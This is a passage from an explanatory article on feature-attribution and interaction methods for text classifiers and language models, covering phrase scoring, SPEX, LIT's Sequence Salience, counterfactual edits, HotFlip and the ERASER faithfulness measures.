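Interactions are also negative when two words are redundant. Suppose a review scores 2 with "dull", "boring" or both, and 0 with neither. The interaction is 2 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −2. As with "terrible" and "boring" earlier, leave-one-out gives each word 0, while Shapley values split the score and give each word 1.

In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) interpret negative interactions as redundancy. This works when both words push the output in the same direction, but not in general. If we explain the score for "positive" in the first example, reversing all the signs, the interaction between "not" and "ultimate" becomes −4. These words are not redundant, since "not" reverses the effect of "ultimate".

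### Adding scores or removing the phrase

The easiest way to score a phrase is to add up or average its tokens' scores. Another way is to remove the whole phrase at once and record how the output changes. The table applies these options to the two examples, averaging over the two relevant words.

| Way of scoring the phrase | "dull and boring" | "not the ultimate" |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of leave-one-out scores | 0 | 6 |
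| Average of leave-one-out scores | 0 | 3 |
| Sum of Shapley values | 2 | 2 |
| Average of Shapley values | 1 | 1 |
| Removal of the whole phrase | 2 | 2 |

The leave-one-out sum for "dull and boring" is zero, which is badly misleading because no other words are behind the prediction. For "not the ultimate", the sum is three times the effect of removing the phrase. In both cases the error equals the interaction. Averaging adds another problem, because neutral words pull the average toward zero. Counting "and" as part of "dull and boring" lowers the phrase's average Shapley value from 1 to 0.67, although "and" has no effect.

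The Shapley values add up to the effect of removing the phrase here only because no word outside the phrase matters. Suppose the review also contains "tedious", which is enough on its own for a score of 2. Removing "dull and boring" now changes nothing, so the phrase gets 0. The three negative words share the 2 equally, so the Shapley values of "dull" and "boring" add up to 1.33. If we instead run the classifier on the phrase alone, as Jin and colleagues do for comparison, the score is 2. All three scores are correct, but they measure different things. A salience map that shows only one of them doesn't reveal that "tedious" makes them differ.

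### Methods built for phrases

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, tried to isolate a phrase's contribution inside the model. Their method, contextual decomposition, was designed for LSTMs. An LSTM updates a list of numbers as it reads, and the method splits each of these numbers into two parts:

h = β + γ

Here β comes from the phrase alone, and γ from everything that involves other words. The split is straightforward where the model only adds numbers. Where it multiplies two of them, the result is

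(β₁ + γ₁)(β₂ + γ₂) = β₁β₂ + β₁γ₂ + γ₁β₂ + γ₁γ₂

and, leaving constants aside, the phrase keeps only β₁β₂. If the two numbers are 2 + 1 and 3 + 4, their product is 21, of which the phrase gets 6 and the remainder gets 15. For functions that bend, the method averages the effect of β with and without the other contributions. The last β then determines how much of the logit belongs to the phrase.

One example from Murdoch and colleagues is "used to be my favorite", from a Yelp review. Leave-one-out, Integrated Gradients and two other methods scored "favorite" as neutral or negative. Contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. The researchers found a similar pattern in film reviews where a long phrase had the opposite sentiment to the whole review. Summing the word scores from Integrated Gradients gave negative scores to 87% of the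 positive phrases. Contextual decomposition separated positive from negative phrases better than the other methods.

These results are less damaging to the other methods than they seem. "Favorite" may well make "used to be my favorite" more negative, just as "ultimate" makes "not the ultimate thriller" more negative. A negative score for the word would then correctly reflect the effect of deleting it. The tests also compare scores with the weights of a simpler model or with people's sentiment labels, so a good result is better evidence that a method is plausible than that it is faithful.

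Murdoch and colleagues also used their scores to measure interactions. They took the score of a negated phrase and subtracted the scores of the negation and of the words it negates. The results clearly separated phrases like "isn't a bad film" from phrases like "isn't very interesting". A method that scores a phrase by adding up the scores of its words can't measure interactions this way, because the difference is always zero.

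The subtraction works only if each part is scored without the other's influence. In our example, the phrase scores 2 and its parts score 1 and −3 alone, so the difference is 4. With the leave-one-out scores of 5 and 1, the difference is 2 − 5 − 1 = −4, which has the right size but the wrong sign. Jin and colleagues therefore require a phrase's score to be independent of its context. They show that contextual decomposition doesn't fully meet this requirement, because its rule for nonlinear functions uses the sentence's γ.

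Their own method, sampling and occlusion, changes the context many times:

1. Use a language model to replace words near the phrase with others that could plausibly appear there.
2. Run the classifier on the new text, with the phrase present and with padding tokens in its place.
3. Repeat this for K samples and average the differences in output.

In symbols, with x̂ₖ for the k-th altered text, the score of phrase p is

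φ(p) = (1/K) × Σₖ [f(x̂ₖ) − f(x̂ₖ without p)]

Jin and colleagues sampled 10 neighbouring words and used K = 20. Suppose we score "ultimate" this way and "not" appears in 2 of the 20 altered texts. "Ultimate" adds 1 in those two and subtracts 3 in the other 18, so its score is (2 × 1 − 18 × 3) / 20 = −2.6.

For a BERT model trained on film reviews, these scores correlated at 0.66 with people's sentiment ratings of phrases, compared with 0.41 for removing the phrase from the original sentence and 0.31 for contextual decomposition. For an LSTM, the correlations were much closer together, at 0.56, 0.49 and 0.47. The standard was again human ratings, which favour methods that recover a phrase's ordinary meaning.

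A phrase can therefore be scored apart from its sentence, at least approximately, but the score then describes the phrase's typical effect across many sentences. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this by calling their approach a form of global explanation, which concerns a model's average behaviour. The −2.6 correctly suggests that the classifier usually treats "ultimate" as praise, but it is a poor guide to the actual review, where deleting the word lowers the score for "negative" by 1. Someone trying to understand a wrong prediction needs to know both the word's usual effect and its effect in that review.

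### Interactions in large models

Another option is to leave the phrase in its sentence and report the interactions alongside the word scores. In a longer text, the interaction between two words i and j can depend on which other words are present. For a set T of other words, it is

Δ(T) = f(T ∪ {i, j}) − f(T ∪ {i}) − f(T ∪ {j}) + f(T)

An interaction index averages this over the possible sets T, and different indices use different weights. In the review with "tedious", the interaction between "dull" and "boring" is −2 when "tedious" is absent and 0 when it is present. The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices, two common choices, both average these values to −1.

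A long text has too many combinations of words to test them all. A review of 20 words has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and Kang and colleagues report that existing methods could handle only about 20 words or other input units. Their method, SPEX, extends this to about 1,000. It runs the model on the text with different, carefully chosen sets of words masked, then looks for a small number of interactions that account for the outputs. In "Her acting never fails to impress", it finds the interaction between "never" and "fails". Methods that score single words give both words a positive score, which hides that they form a double negative.

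SPEX depends on most interactions being close to zero, and Kang and colleagues warn that it can fail otherwise. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) supports this assumption with a test on 20 randomly selected inputs, in which only a few interactions were large across the language models and datasets tested.

Finding interactions still takes many model runs. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) report in *ProxySPEX* that SPEX needs about 20,000 runs to find interactions among up to five units in an input of 100. They noticed that large interactions tend to be hierarchical, so that if three words interact strongly, pairs of those words usually do too. To use this pattern, ProxySPEX trains decision trees to predict the model's output on masked texts, then extracts the interactions from the trees. It needs about a tenth as many runs as SPEX for equally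 accurate results. Even so, the experiments used roughly 4,000 to 16,000 runs for a 256-word review, while leave-one-out needs 257.

Butler and colleagues found that ProxySPEX predicted the outputs for masked texts about 15% to 25% more accurately than a linear model with one weight per input unit. This is good evidence that interactions matter. However, a random mask hides about half of the words, so the test mostly measures accuracy on badly damaged text. An approximation could be accurate on such text and still mispredict the effect of changing one phrase in an otherwise intact review.

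The trees don't imitate the model perfectly, which can bias the interactions read from them. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) adds an optional correction based on the difference between the trees' outputs and the model's. Its method, ProxySHAP, had lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets. The correction becomes unreliable for larger groups of words, and Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 units. For longer inputs, the number of runs should be far greater than nᵏ⁻¹, where n is the number of units and k is the size of the largest group. For triples in a 100-word text, that means far more than 10,000 runs.

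These methods also return more than a person can easily take in. In the ProxySPEX experiments, it took about 200 terms to match the accuracy of the full set, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that reviewing interactions by hand can be slow. In practice, users look at the largest few, as Kang and colleagues did for a variant of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. GPT-4o mini gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SPEX identified an interaction among both mentions of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever" that worked against the correct answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may be overfitted to the original puzzle. The interaction fits this explanation, but it would also fit others, and rewording those four words would test it more directly.

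### Grouped scores in Sequence Salience

The Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT) uses the approach that needs the least computation, adding up token scores. Its module for generated text, Sequence Salience, was added in version 1.1, according to LIT's *Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*. The module computes Grad L2 Norm or Grad · Input for each token, sums the scores within the chosen unit, such as a sentence, and adjusts the colours to the new range. Users can also define their own units.

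Grouping scores makes long prompts much easier to inspect. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* describes a developer who uses Gemma, a language model from Google, to recommend dishes. Gemma's response for someone who can't eat eggs describes a quiche as "worth trying". The prompt contains three worked examples, and the sentence-level map shades the analysis of onion soup in one of them dark. The developer finds the mistake in the next line, which recommends the soup to a person who dislikes onions. The grouped scores showed which example to read first, though the developer still had to read it to find the mistake.

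Summing favours long segments. Grad L2 Norm scores are never negative, so 20 tokens with a score of 0.02 each add up to 0.40. A three-token sentence with scores of 0.30, 0.02 and 0.02 gets only 0.34, although it contains by far the most important token. The paper acknowledges that long segments may look too important, but reports from informal use that this isn't a major problem because punctuation and other short segments don't get high scores. This doesn't rule out high totals for long, unimportant sentences, which readers can easily check for by switching back to the token view.

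Grad · Input has a different problem, since positive and negative scores can cancel out. A sentence whose two important words score 0.5 and −0.5 totals zero and looks irrelevant. With either method, the sum also leaves out interactions between sentences. If two worked examples in a prompt teach the model the same thing, you can't tell from their scores that one could be deleted without any effect.

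Generated text complicates scoring further because each token depends on both the prompt and what the model has already written. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, point out that scores for the prompt usually omit influence that passes through the earlier output. Suppose a recommendation depends 80% on an analysis the model has just written and 20% on sentence A of the prompt. If the analysis depends 90% on sentence B and 10% on sentence A, the total influence of B is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, even though its direct score is zero.

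Sequence Salience colours the earlier output as well as the prompt, so a user could notice that the analysis is dark, select it and look at its scores. Walker and Ewetz automate this by multiplying scores along every path from the prompt to the selected output. They report that this improves faithfulness by up to 40% on average over summing direct scores. Their method sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1, so it can't show that a phrase worked against an output.

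## What does a what-if edit to one sentence show?

In a what-if edit, the user changes a text x into x′, runs the model on both and takes the difference f(x′) − f(x). This difference is the exact effect of that edit on the model's output for that sentence, and computing it requires no baseline input or linear approximation. It is harder to interpret when someone uses it to support a wider claim, such as that a salience map is right or that a classifier understands negation. LIT's developers have published three worked examples, and in each at least one conclusion goes further than the edits support.

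### "Not the ultimate" gangster movie

Tenney and colleagues (2020) asked how well a BERT sentiment classifier handles negation. They found 56 sentences containing "not" in part of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, and the model had classified all of them correctly. To check whether this was "truly robust", they picked one negative review, "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie." The salience maps highlighted "not" and "ultimate". Deleting "not" made the prediction strongly positive, and replacing "ultimate" with "worst" in the original sentence made it mildly positive.

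PAIR describes the same example in a later tutorial but reports 67 sentences and 91% accuracy, and neither account explains why the figures differ. That accuracy is slightly above the model's accuracy on the whole dataset, but it still means about six errors. The tutorial mentions only one edit, deleting "not", yet it concludes that the model "handles negation correctly".

The deletion can't support that conclusion, because a classifier that doesn't model negation could produce the same result. For example, a classifier could add up word scores and label a sentence "positive" when the total is above zero. It might give "ultimate" a score of 3, "worst" −5, and "not" −4, treating "not" as just another negative word.

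| Relevant words | Adding classifier | BERT's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| "not", "ultimate" | −1 | negative |
| "ultimate" | 3 | strongly positive |
| "not", "worst" | −9 | mildly positive |
| "worst" | −5 | not reported |

The adding classifier passes the deletion test. It would also classify many sentences with "not" correctly if most of them were negative reviews, so high accuracy on such sentences wouldn't rule it out either. It fails only when "worst" replaces "ultimate", because it could become more positive after this edit only if it scored "worst" as more positive than "ultimate". BERT's mildly positive prediction is therefore good evidence that the effect of "not" depends on the word it negates, at least in this sentence. The later tutorial leaves out this replacement, which is the more informative of the two edits. Running the model on the fourth sentence, "It's the worst depression-era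 gangster movie", would supply the last number needed to calculate the interaction.

These edits don't confirm the rest of the map either. Deleting "not" shows that "not" matters here, but it provides no evidence about "depression-era" or "gangster". If the map gives those words low scores, someone has to edit them too to check those scores.

### Deletion, opposites and neutral words

Deleting "not" and replacing "ultimate" with "worst" are different kinds of edit. A deletion tests whether the prediction depends on the word. A neutral replacement keeps the sentence's structure and tests whether the word's particular meaning matters. An opposite tests how the model responds to the contrast between two words, so its result depends on the new word as much as on the old one. The table gives invented probabilities of "negative" from two classifiers.

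| Edit | Text | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "a dull film about chess" | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Deletion | "a film about chess" | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Neutral word | "a recent film about chess" | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Opposite | "a gripping film about chess" | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Classifier B ignores "dull" and calls the review negative because of "chess". But replacing "dull" with "gripping" has the same large effect on both classifiers, because B responds to "gripping". Someone who tried only that replacement would wrongly conclude that B had relied on "dull". Even for classifier A, about half of the change comes from the new word. A's probability for the negative label falls by 0.45 when "recent" replaces "dull", and by another 0.46 when "gripping" replaces "recent".

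Replacing "ultimate" with "worst" has the same drawback. The edit shows that the model distinguishes the two words after "not", but it doesn't show how much "ultimate" contributed to the original prediction. A more neutral version, such as "It's not the first depression-era gangster movie", would test that better.

Deleting "dull" works well because it leaves a normal phrase, "a film about chess", but deleting a noun or verb often breaks the sentence. For this reason, *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) uses a generator to rewrite the highlighted tokens instead of deleting them. Replacing a word with a neutral one also keeps the sentence intact. However, people can disagree about which words are neutral, and the model may have learned an association with any of them, so it is safer to try two or three.

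### "A sometimes tedious film"

In the second example, PAIR replaced "sometimes" with "often", then "tedious" with "exciting", and finally made both changes. The table shows the model's predictions and the scores for "sometimes" or "often".

| Words in the review | Prediction | LIME | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sometimes tedious" | negative | positive | strongly positive |
| "often tedious" | negative | negative, about the same size | little change |
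| "sometimes exciting" | positive, very confident | negative | weakly positive |
| "often exciting" | positive, slightly more confident | strongly positive | strongly positive |

In this short text, the choice between "tedious" and "exciting" determines the predicted class, whichever adverb comes before it. The LIME score for "sometimes" changes sign when only the adjective changes. This needn't be an error, because "sometimes" may soften whatever follows it, making "tedious" less negative and "exciting" less positive. PAIR gives roughly this explanation.

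However, the explanation rests on what the words ordinarily mean, so it mainly shows that the scores are plausible. It also doesn't fit both methods equally well. For "sometimes exciting", LIME gives "sometimes" a negative score while Integrated Gradients gives it a weakly positive one, and PAIR describes both as justified. If both scores are for the positive class, PAIR's rule for reading signs leads to opposite predictions about the effect of deleting "sometimes". Running the model on "an exciting film" would show which prediction is right, but PAIR doesn't report that edit.

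Replacing "sometimes" with "often" is a different test, and you need the scores from both sentences to predict its result. Suppose "sometimes" has a leave-one-out score of 0.04 for the positive class and "often" has −0.04. Both scores compare a sentence with the same text without the adverb, so the replacement must lower the probability of "positive" by 0.08. LIME scores allow only a rough version of this calculation because they come from many altered texts. PAIR reports that the review stayed negative, but that is compatible with a drop of 0.08, no change or a small rise, so you would need the probabilities to test the prediction.

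Some of the sign changes may have a simpler explanation. PAIR labelled the new sentences 0 if they contained "tedious" and 1 if they contained "exciting". LIT can take the class to explain from the label field. If it did so here, the explained class changed from "negative" to "positive" along with the adjective. The probabilities in a two-class classifier add up to one, so switching the class reverses the sign of every LIME score, even for the same sentence and model. PAIR doesn't name the class it explained, but its interpretation makes sense only if the class was "positive" throughout. Keeping the class fixed would avoid this problem when repeating the comparison.

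### "Actress" and "actor"

PAIR's remaining example is a negative review of a film with a female lead. Integrated Gradients gave "actress" and "her" positive scores for the negative class, while LIME gave both small negative ones. To check whether the model was being sexist, PAIR changed "actress" to "actor" and "her" to "his". The prediction stayed negative with about the same confidence, and the importance scores barely changed. PAIR concluded that the model "isn't displaying sexist behavior", at least in this example, and was relying on words unrelated to gender.

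Changing these two words together had almost no effect on this prediction, but that doesn't show which method was right about them. Both methods compare "actress" with some form of absent text, whereas the edit compares it with "actor". If "actress" and "actor" push the review towards "negative" by the same amount, the swap changes nothing and the positive score is correct. The swap also changes nothing if both words push slightly the other way by the same amount, in which case the negative score is correct. Replacing "actress" with "performer" would be a better test of the word itself, though it would show less about gender.

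The effects of the two word changes may also have cancelled out. Changing "actress" to "actor" could raise the probability of "negative" by 0.05, and changing "her" to "his" could lower it by the same amount. To rule this out, one would have to make each change separately, even though "the lead actor" followed by "her" reads less naturally.

PAIR expected a sexist model to give the opposite prediction after the edit. That test is too strict, because a bias can shift the output without changing the label. If changing the gender always lowers the "negative" logit by 0.5 relative to the other logit, a probability of 0.993 for "negative" falls only to 0.989, but a probability of 0.55 falls to 0.43 and the prediction reverses. Confident predictions are therefore poor tests for bias unless the user records the logits. Other high-scoring words in PAIR's review, such as "hampered", may have kept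 the model confident.

Even a carefully measured effect of zero would apply to only one review. Bias often becomes visible only across many sentences, as it did in another case study by Tenney and colleagues. They tested a model that decides which person a pronoun refers to, using sentences about occupations in which fewer than 25% of workers are women. When the correct answer was the person with that occupation, the model was right 83% of the time for male pronouns but only 37.5% of the time for female ones. A user who happened to pick one of the female-pronoun sentences it got right would have found no error.

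### Why a score may not predict an edit

Importance scores can be an unreliable guide to what an edit would do, though people often use them that way. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that satisfy a property called linearity and whose scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. For a sufficiently varied class of models, someone who sees only these scores can't be sure of doing better than random guessing about how the model responds to a changed input.

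An input can have the same importance score in two models even though a small edit to it has opposite effects. Suppose each model has a single input x, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 2. The first model's output rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 2. The second model's output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 1, then falls to 1 at x = 2. Scores must add up to the difference in output between the baseline and the actual input, so x gets a score of 1 in both models. But increasing x slightly from 2 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's, because the effect of a small edit depends on how the output changes near the actual input rather than over the whole distance from the baseline.

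The theorem shows that a high score doesn't guarantee an effect, but it is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often the scores mislead users of an actual language model. Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight datasets, but these contained tables and images, not text. They recommend defining the question precisely and running the model repeatedly on changed inputs, which is usually practical for one sentence.

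*Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals* (Ye, Nair and Durrett, 2021) describes a model that correctly answered "yes" when asked whether two films were both documentaries. Integrated Gradients and a second method gave high scores to the word "documentary" in both films' descriptions, so a reader would naturally assume that the model had compared the two. Ye and colleagues replaced one "documentary" with "romance", then the other, then both. The model answered "yes" every time, although its answer should have changed if it had compared the films.

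Another method, which scores pairs of tokens, suggested that "documentary" hardly mattered. Its map looked less plausible but better predicted the model's behaviour. This fits the broader finding by Ye and colleagues that pair scores worked better than single-token scores on questions like this one, where the model has to connect several pieces of information.

The three edits are good evidence against the comparison, but weaker evidence that "documentary" had no effect on the answer. The answer may have depended on some type of film being mentioned, no matter which. The test also counted only changes of answer, so it would have missed a fall in the probability of "yes" from 0.99 to 0.60. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their edits weren't entirely realistic, because one of the films was about smoking, an unlikely subject for a romance.

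The salience map and the output can change independently, so one has to look at the output to find out whether an edit worked. Comparing the maps before and after the edit, as PAIR did with "actress", is not enough. In a tutorial for the Learning Interpretability Tool, the developer corrected the faulty onion soup example in the restaurant prompt. The model then responded correctly about the quiche, although the map looked largely the same. In another case, a model answered $995 to a school maths problem whose answer was $895. Removing some calculator annotations from the prompt made the map focus much more strongly on the relevant numbers, but the answer was still wrong.

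### Automatic edits

LIT can also generate edits, which saves time when testing many sentences. According to PAIR, the word replacer makes substitutions the user specifies, such as "great" to "terrible", and Ablation Flip drops tokens to try to change the prediction. A scrambler puts the words in random order, which tests whether word order matters, but we learn little from it about any one word.

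HotFlip looks for replacements that change the prediction. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, designed it to fool classifiers. It uses the gradient to estimate how much each possible replacement would increase the model's loss, a measure of how far the output is from the gold label. If a token has the embedding e and the gradient g, replacing it with a token whose embedding is e′ changes the loss by approximately

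g₁(e′₁ − e₁) + … + g_d(e′_d − e_d)

One backward pass is enough to estimate the effect of every possible single replacement. The same formula works for any explained output, and it shows why Grad · Input can't predict the effect of a replacement. Starting from the original embedding, the new word's embedding may lie in a quite different direction than zero does. In the earlier example, a token with the embedding (0.5, −1) and the gradient (2, 1) had a Grad · Input score of zero, but replacing it with a token at (1, 0) changes the output by an estimated 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2.

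Like Grad · Input, the formula gives only a straight-line estimate, so the user still has to run the edited sentence through the model. The edit may also change the sentence's meaning. Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that a classifier should change its prediction when "good" becomes "bad". To find mistakes, they allowed only replacements with similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and they did not replace common function words. One successful edit changed "good" to "terrific" in "'enigma' is a good name for a movie this deliberately obtuse and unapproachable". The edited review is just as negative, but the classifier got it wrong.

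With these restrictions, Ebrahimi and colleagues could fool the classifier on only 41 reviews, or 2% of those it had classified correctly. A HotFlip edit shows that one change can reverse a prediction. But HotFlip searches for such changes, so its success is not a fair test of whether the original word was important. "Terrific" may just be a very strong word for that model.

### A procedure for one sentence

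Ye and colleagues start with a hypothesis about the model, collect realistic edits that could refute it, and check whether the scores from the original text alone predict the results. Someone with a single puzzling prediction can do much the same. For example, they could test Wexler and Tenney's observation that "laughable" seemed to be raising a review's positive score. Wexler and Tenney published the importance map but reported no edit, so the claim is still a hypothesis.

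1. Select the class to explain and write down what the score predicts before running any edits. If "laughable" has a positive score for "positive", removing it should lower that probability. A leave-one-out score also predicts how far, but normalised scores predict at most the direction and the order of the effects. Grad L2 Norm doesn't predict a direction.
2. Make several edits to the phrase. Delete it if the sentence remains readable, and try two neutral words and a near-synonym such as "ridiculous".
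3. Make the same kinds of edit to phrases with low scores. Choose phrases of similar length and type, because replacing "the" is not a fair comparison with replacing an adjective.
4. Record the probabilities or logits for every version, along with the predicted label.
5. Repeat the test on other sentences.

Writing the prediction down first matters because we can make almost any result look sensible afterwards. We could explain a lower positive score by saying that "laughable" is an insult, or a higher one by saying that the model associates the word with laughter and comedies. Replacing "laughable" with "ridiculous" helps to test the second explanation. "Ridiculous" has a similar meaning but doesn't contain "laugh", so the probability of "positive" should fall if the explanation is right. If it stays the same, the association with laughter is probably not the reason.

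Edits to the low-scored phrases serve as controls. Suppose neutral replacements for "laughable" lower the probability of "positive" by 0.25 on average. This strongly supports the score if similar edits to low-scored phrases change the probability by 0.02, but not if they change it by 0.20, because then nearly any edit would affect the prediction. Controls can also reveal words that the map missed. If editing "laughable" has no effect, another phrase may be enough to keep the prediction positive, as with "terrible" and "boring" earlier. Editing both phrases together would test this.

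Testing four edits to each of two high-scored and two low-scored phrases takes only 17 runs, including the original. But with only four phrases, the two high-scored ones would have the two largest effects one time in six even if the scores were unrelated to the effects. Getting the same result in eight out of ten sentences would be very unlikely by chance.

Those further sentences mostly test whether the pattern is general. If "laughable" raises the positive score in most reviews that contain it, the developer has found a fault that more training data might correct. If it does so only in the original review, the first edits are still evidence about that prediction, but the developer has little reason to expect the same error elsewhere.

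## How are scores tested when the model's reasons are unknown?

Editing a sentence by hand can test one salience map, but it is too slow for comparing attribution methods over thousands of predictions, so researchers automate the test. They remove the words with the highest scores, run the model again and check whether the output changes as the scores imply. They have no list of the model's true reasons to compare the scores with, except in experiments where they planted the cause of a prediction themselves. How they remove the words therefore matters a lot.

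### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The two standard measures come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the snippets of text that support each answer. Comparing importance scores with those snippets only tests whether the scores are plausible. To test faithfulness, DeYoung and colleagues run the model on two shortened versions of the text. If f(x) is the probability of the predicted class for the text x, and r is the set of words with the highest scores, then

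comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

Removing the important words should lower the probability, so comprehensiveness should be high. Keeping only those words should leave the probability unchanged, so sufficiency should be low, despite its name.

Our made-up classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.98 if a review contains any negative word and 0.50 if it contains none. The table shows both measures for "this movie was terrible and boring!" with different words highlighted.

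| Highlighted words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "terrible" | 0.98 − 0.98 = 0 | 0.98 − 0.98 = 0 |
| "terrible", "boring" | 0.98 − 0.50 = 0.48 | 0.98 − 0.98 = 0 |
| "movie" | 0.98 − 0.98 = 0 | 0.98 − 0.50 = 0.48 |
| every word | 0.98 − 0.50 = 0.48 | 0.98 − 0.98 = 0 |

The word "terrible" is enough for the prediction but not necessary, so it gets a perfect score for sufficiency and zero for necessity. Highlighting every word gets a perfect score on both measures, so a fair comparison has to fix the number of words. DeYoung and colleagues use the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the results.

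When r is a single word, comprehensiveness is that word's leave-one-out score. The measure therefore tests importance only as the effect of removing words, and it can give low ratings to scores that are correct as shares or sensitivities.

In the benchmark's results, LIME did best on most datasets. On film reviews its comprehensiveness was 0.187, compared with 0.142 for gradients, 0.129 for attention weights and 0.058 for random scores. LIME has an advantage on this test because it also computes its scores by removing words. Attention weights were closer than LIME's scores to the snippets people had marked, but on e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, their sufficiency was 0.583, worse than the 0.487 of random scores. DeYoung and colleagues offer the measures as a starting point and say the best way to measure faithfulness is an open question.

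### Off-distribution text

Both measures rely on the model's output for text with words deleted. To test the top 20% of a 20-word review for sufficiency, you delete 16 words and have the model classify the other four. Sentiment classifiers are trained on whole reviews, so four leftover words are unlike their training data, and the model's output for them may not tell us much about the original prediction.

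Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that replacing words is a problem because people expect importance scores to reflect what a model has learned from its data. The data don't determine how the model responds to text unlike any it has seen, so accidents such as the random numbers at the start of training have more influence there. The usual objection is that nobody can tell whether the probability fell because information was missing or because the input was strange. Hase and colleagues don't find this convincing for a single trained model, since replacing the words clearly caused the fall.

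Their example is a BERT model trained to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. To score a word, we replace it with a mask token and record the change in output. The mask token was not in the dictionary, so the model has learned nothing about its sentiment. Suppose the model gives "fine" a 0.60 probability of being positive. If it happens to give the mask token 0.30, the score of "fine" is 0.30. If another training run happens to give the mask token 0.80, the score is −0.20, even though both models may have learned exactly the same thing about "fine".

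Some ways of removing words reduce a model's accuracy more than others. Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model, on two datasets. They then removed the same random tokens in five ways and measured how accurate the models remained. The models stayed most accurate when tokens were replaced with a mask token or hidden from the model's attention. Setting the tokens' embeddings to zero, the usual baseline for Integrated Gradients, left BERT up to 10.45 percentage points less accurate on film reviews than using mask tokens.

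Averaging the predictions over plausible replacement words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, which is surprising because it produces the most natural text. But accuracy may be a poor measure of how familiar the text is to the model. A plausible replacement can add misleading evidence, so the model may have been wrong about familiar text.

### Input reduction

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, showed that a model can respond very differently from a person to what remains of a text after words are removed. Their procedure, input reduction, removes the word that is least important according to Grad · Input, recomputes the scores and repeats both steps as long as the prediction stays the same. We might expect the remaining words to be the important ones.

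In one example, a model answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a paragraph about Nikola Tesla. Input reduction shortened the question to "did". The model still gave the correct answer, "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. The sufficiency of "did" is therefore 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13, which is better than a perfect score of zero. In another, a model classified "Two man is dancing on the street" as contradicting a description of a man and woman dancing. It gave the same classification from "dancing" alone, but its confidence fell from 0.977 to 0.706.

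These examples were typical. On average, the questions shrank to 2.3 words and the sentences in the contradiction task to 1.5. People who saw the shortened questions scored 32 out of 100, compared with 81 for the originals. People were almost evenly split when asked to choose between a shortened question and random words from the same original question.

Feng and colleagues think the models were overconfident because nobody had trained them to be unsure about nonsense. This fits the results, but the remnants may still contain information the models can use, even if they look meaningless to us. The model still had the paragraph about Tesla, which describes only one thing he did with the money, so it may have hardly needed the question. Running it with no question would test this. Feng and colleagues also gave 150 of the shortened sentences to a second model with a different design, and it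 made the same prediction 81.3% of the time. We wouldn't expect two models to agree so often if their responses were accidents of training. It seems more likely that both had learned the same crude patterns from the dataset, in which case a remnant such as "dancing" could be a faithful but implausible explanation.

The models in this study are older than BERT, so their exact numbers may not apply to current models. Sufficiency is still hard to interpret, because a high probability when only some words are kept can mean that those words caused the prediction, that the model would have made the same prediction without any of the words, or that it responds oddly to fragments.

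### Comparison with random words

One way to separate these possibilities is to compare the highlighted words with random ones. If any two words from a review preserve the prediction, then finding two that do is not evidence that a method works. DeYoung and colleagues reported results for random scores, but only as averages over whole datasets. *ICE*, a preprint by Basu and Chakraborty (2026), makes the comparison separately for each text, using two ways of removing words.

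For each text, the procedure keeps the highlighted words, removes the rest and computes how much of the model's original response survives. This is the retained signal:

retained signal = [f(r) − f(empty)] / [f(x) − f(empty)]

Here f(empty) is the probability the model gives the class when it has no text to classify. Subtracting it corrects for predictions the model would have made anyway. Repeating the calculation for 50 random sets, each with as many tokens as the highlighted words, gives the win rate, the share of random sets that the highlighted words beat.

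The preprint uses the review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as an example, with "gorgeous" and "seductive" highlighted. The model gives "positive" a probability of 0.78 for the full review and 0.50 for an empty one. Deletion removes the other words, leaving "gorgeous seductive". Retrieval infill replaces them with words from other texts, giving "gorgeous a seductive an".

| | Deletion | Infill |
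|---|---|---|
| Probability of "positive" | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Retained signal | 0.22 / 0.28 = 0.79 | 0.11 / 0.28 = 0.39 |
| Win rate | 92% | 68% |

The same two words keep about four fifths of the signal in one test and two fifths in the other. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that the explanation is faithful under deletion but only weakly faithful under infill, although a win rate of 68% is above their own 60% cut-off for faithfulness. They also don't discuss what happens when the model gives the class a lower probability on the full text than on the empty one. The formula's denominator is then negative, so word sets that preserve the prediction better get a lower retained signal.

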